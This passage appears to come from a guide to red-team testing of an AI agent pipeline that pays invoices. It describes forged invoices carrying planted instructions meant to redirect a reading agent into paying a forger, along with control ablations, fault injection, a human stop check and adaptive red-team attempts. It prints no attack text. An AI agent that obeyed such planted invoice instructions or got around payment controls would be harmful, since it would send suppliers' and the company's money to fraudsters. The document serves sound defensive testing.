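The company could run its test in a sandbox with the same models, instructions and permissions as the real pipeline, and a dummy bank that records every payment order. Each run would process ten invoices, which takes five minutes at normal speed. One of the first invoices would be forged. Two later ones would be genuine invoices from the same supplier, because the false account number stays in the record and could affect those payments too. The tester would restore the database after each run.

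If the reading agent ignores the planted line, none of the later controls are tested. In half of the runs, the tester would therefore insert the forger's account number directly into the form before it reaches the records agent. Runs would count only if the false number reached that agent. If 300 such runs produced no payment to the forger, the upper limit on the escape rate would be about 1 per cent for forgeries like these. The 300 runs would take 25 hours of processing, or two and a half hours with ten copies of the pipeline. The forgeries would need to vary in supplier, layout and wording, because 300 copies of one invoice would be little better than a single test.

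The company would process the same invoices repeatedly: without controls, with each control alone, and with all controls together. Because the payment limit can't stop a single forgery, some runs should contain 50 forged invoices at once. Others should contain a failed database and two agents that keep returning a task to each other, faults that breakers and budgets are meant to stop.

Another 300 runs would contain no fault, but in each one a supplier would genuinely change banks. The hold on changed accounts would stop all 300 by design, so the useful measure is how long the suppliers wait to be paid. Any other stop in these runs would be unnecessary. In a few further runs, an employee would order the whole pipeline to stop while two payments were queued, then check the dummy bank's record rather than the pipeline's own log.

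Before the first run, the company would write down every threshold and the rules for scoring each stop. Someone who did not build the controls would score the stops. A separate team that knew the controls would then have 50 attempts to get a payment through and could change its method after each one. The company would report how many attempts the team needed, not a percentage. If any payment reached the forger's account in any part of the test with all the controls on, the company would repair the control at fault and restart the count of 300.
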